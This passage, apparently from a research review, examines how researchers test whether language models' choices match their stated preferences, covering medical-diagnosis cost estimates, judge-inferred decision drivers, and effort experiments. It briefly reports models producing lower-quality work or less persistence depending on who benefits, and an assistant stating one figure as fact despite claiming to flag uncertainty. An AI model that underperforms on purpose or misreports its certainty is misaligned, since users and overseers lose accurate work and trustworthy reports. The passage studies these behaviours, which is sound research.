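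Other studies make the choices more consequential. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to perform the tasks they chose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard preference questions with strategic games and found that, in the games, models gave less weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment. So observed choices can also depend on the setting.

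### Separating beliefs from preferences

A choice can contradict a stated preference because the model holds a different belief about the facts. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured beliefs and choices separately. Four models read medical cases. In one prompt they gave the probability p that the patient had a disease, and in another they diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The best choice depends on p and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed disease, as in the rule for accepting a confirmation, but deferring also carries a fixed penalty. The researchers estimated the relative penalties that best explained each model's choices and also asked each model to state its own.

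Suppose a model says that a missed disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If deferring is not an option, it should diagnose the disease whenever it puts the probability above 10%. If it puts the probability at 5% and rules out the disease, its decision fits its stated preference, though a judge might call it a contradiction if the case looks worrying. Any error lies in the model's medical estimate.

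The costs that models reported matched only 24–60% of their decisions, while the estimated costs matched 61–82%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the self-reports, because Yamin and colleagues checked their estimates against the same decisions they had used to make them. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero reproduces those decisions without showing how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm.

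Adding a probability to the prompt changed the models' apparent preferences as well as their beliefs, and the models then acted as if deferring cost more. Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its choices in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes moved them the wrong way. If a model's choices contradict an explicit instruction, that is therefore weak evidence that it resists the instruction, since it may just apply numerical trade-offs badly.

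### Judges that look for the reason

When a transcript contradicts a stated preference, a judge may suggest which other consideration outweighed it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether models can identify such considerations. Models from four families chose between two options, such as drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier choices, gave each attribute a weight and correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices. The study treated the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the driver of that choice.

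The language models' direct self-reports matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of cases, and a score-based judge matched it in 61.3%. This judge was the same language model in a fresh conversation, rating how decisive each attribute was. Its answers were more repeatable than the self-reports. Some of the disagreement with the inferred driver comes from near-ties between two attributes. Where one attribute clearly dominated, self-reports disagreed with the inferred driver in 11.0% of cases and the judge in 18.8%.

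The statistical driver is an inference, so Freedman and Toni tested it by editing the options. In the 314 cases they took where the self-report and the inferred driver differed, removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time. A judge's explanation of a contradiction is therefore better treated as a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by removing the supposed reason and rerunning the scenario.

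Judges can also measure how well a model works for something it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Its sponsor promised to fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three judges, who did not see the promise, compared the texts in pairs.

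The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons by majority vote, excluding ties (95% interval 48.7–53.6%). There was also no reliable effect among the pairs on which all three judges agreed. Excluding split verdicts tends to exaggerate differences, so it is unlikely to have caused this null result, but it leaves fewer pairs for detecting a small effect.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the experiment could have detected a difference. When the prompt urged maximum effort, the judges preferred the resulting text in 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was clear in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. But the effort instruction also made most kinds of text longer, and the judges tended to favour length, so the check shows less about their ability to detect subtler improvements. Quality fell when the sponsor promised a plainly harmful outcome, so the models were not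 just ignoring the promise. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive a donation, so preferences may affect how long a model keeps trying even where they don't affect how well it writes.

### Rival explanations of a contradiction

In the census transcript, the assistant found two population figures and reported one as fact, although it says it prefers to tell users about uncertainty. At least six explanations would fit this behaviour.

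| Explanation | How it would apply | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No stable preference | The assistant claims the preference under one question format and denies it under another | Ask in several unlike formats, several times each |
| Unstated exception | It reports doubts about medicines but not about trivia | Change only what is at stake |
| Competing preference | It also prefers short answers | Remove the reason to be short |
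| Obedience to an instruction | The system prompt demands a single number | Remove the instruction |
| Inability to act | It overlooked the second figure | Ask separately how sure it is, then instruct it to report doubts |
| Judge error | The two figures were for different years, so there was no conflict | Have people read the log, or plant a known conflict |

Hung's design tests for a stable preference, but its results need careful interpretation because inconsistent choices can follow a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that one model's repeated choices can come from several rankings. An assistant that reports conflicting sources in half of its runs might have a weak preference, or it might switch between a cautious way of answering and a terse one, in which case an average over runs would describe neither way of answering.

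Changing one detail at a time, as Gu and colleagues did, can reveal an exception. But a researcher can also invent an exception afterwards to explain any contradiction. Asking the assistant to list its exceptions before it sees the scenarios makes this harder. An exception and a competing preference should also lead to different behaviour. If users explicitly welcome long answers, an assistant that left out the second figure only to be brief should now mention both, while one that makes an exception for trivia should still leave it out. Freedman and Toni's removal test works on the same principle.

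Instructions help separate inability from the other explanations. Suppose an assistant reports the conflict in 40 of 100 similar cases, and in 95 when the prompt tells it to mention any doubt. Inability can explain only a few of the 60 original omissions. If the instruction raises the count only to 45, the assistant probably fails to notice the conflicts or does not recognise them as doubt. Even 95 reports would not be evidence of a preference, because the assistant could just be following the instruction.

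Mahajan and colleagues ran a version of this test by putting each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into the system prompt, with an instruction to follow it strictly. The match between stated and revealed rankings often got worse, including for the Claude models, so a failure to recall the stated values probably doesn't explain the gap. The models may be unable to apply such a long ranking, or the dataset may assign different values to each action than the models do.

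Studies without a judge rule out errors from misread transcripts, but someone still has to decide what each option represents, as with the team leader in Shen, Clark and Mitra's study. VALDI's narrow definition of benevolence raises the same problem for a judge.

It makes sense to check the judge first, because a judge that misreads transcripts will distort the results of every other test. A researcher could draw 50 contradictions at random, have people check the verdicts, and look for instructions that explain the behaviour. Contradictions that are confirmed and not explained by instructions can then go through the more demanding tests, which run the assistant on altered versions of the scenario.
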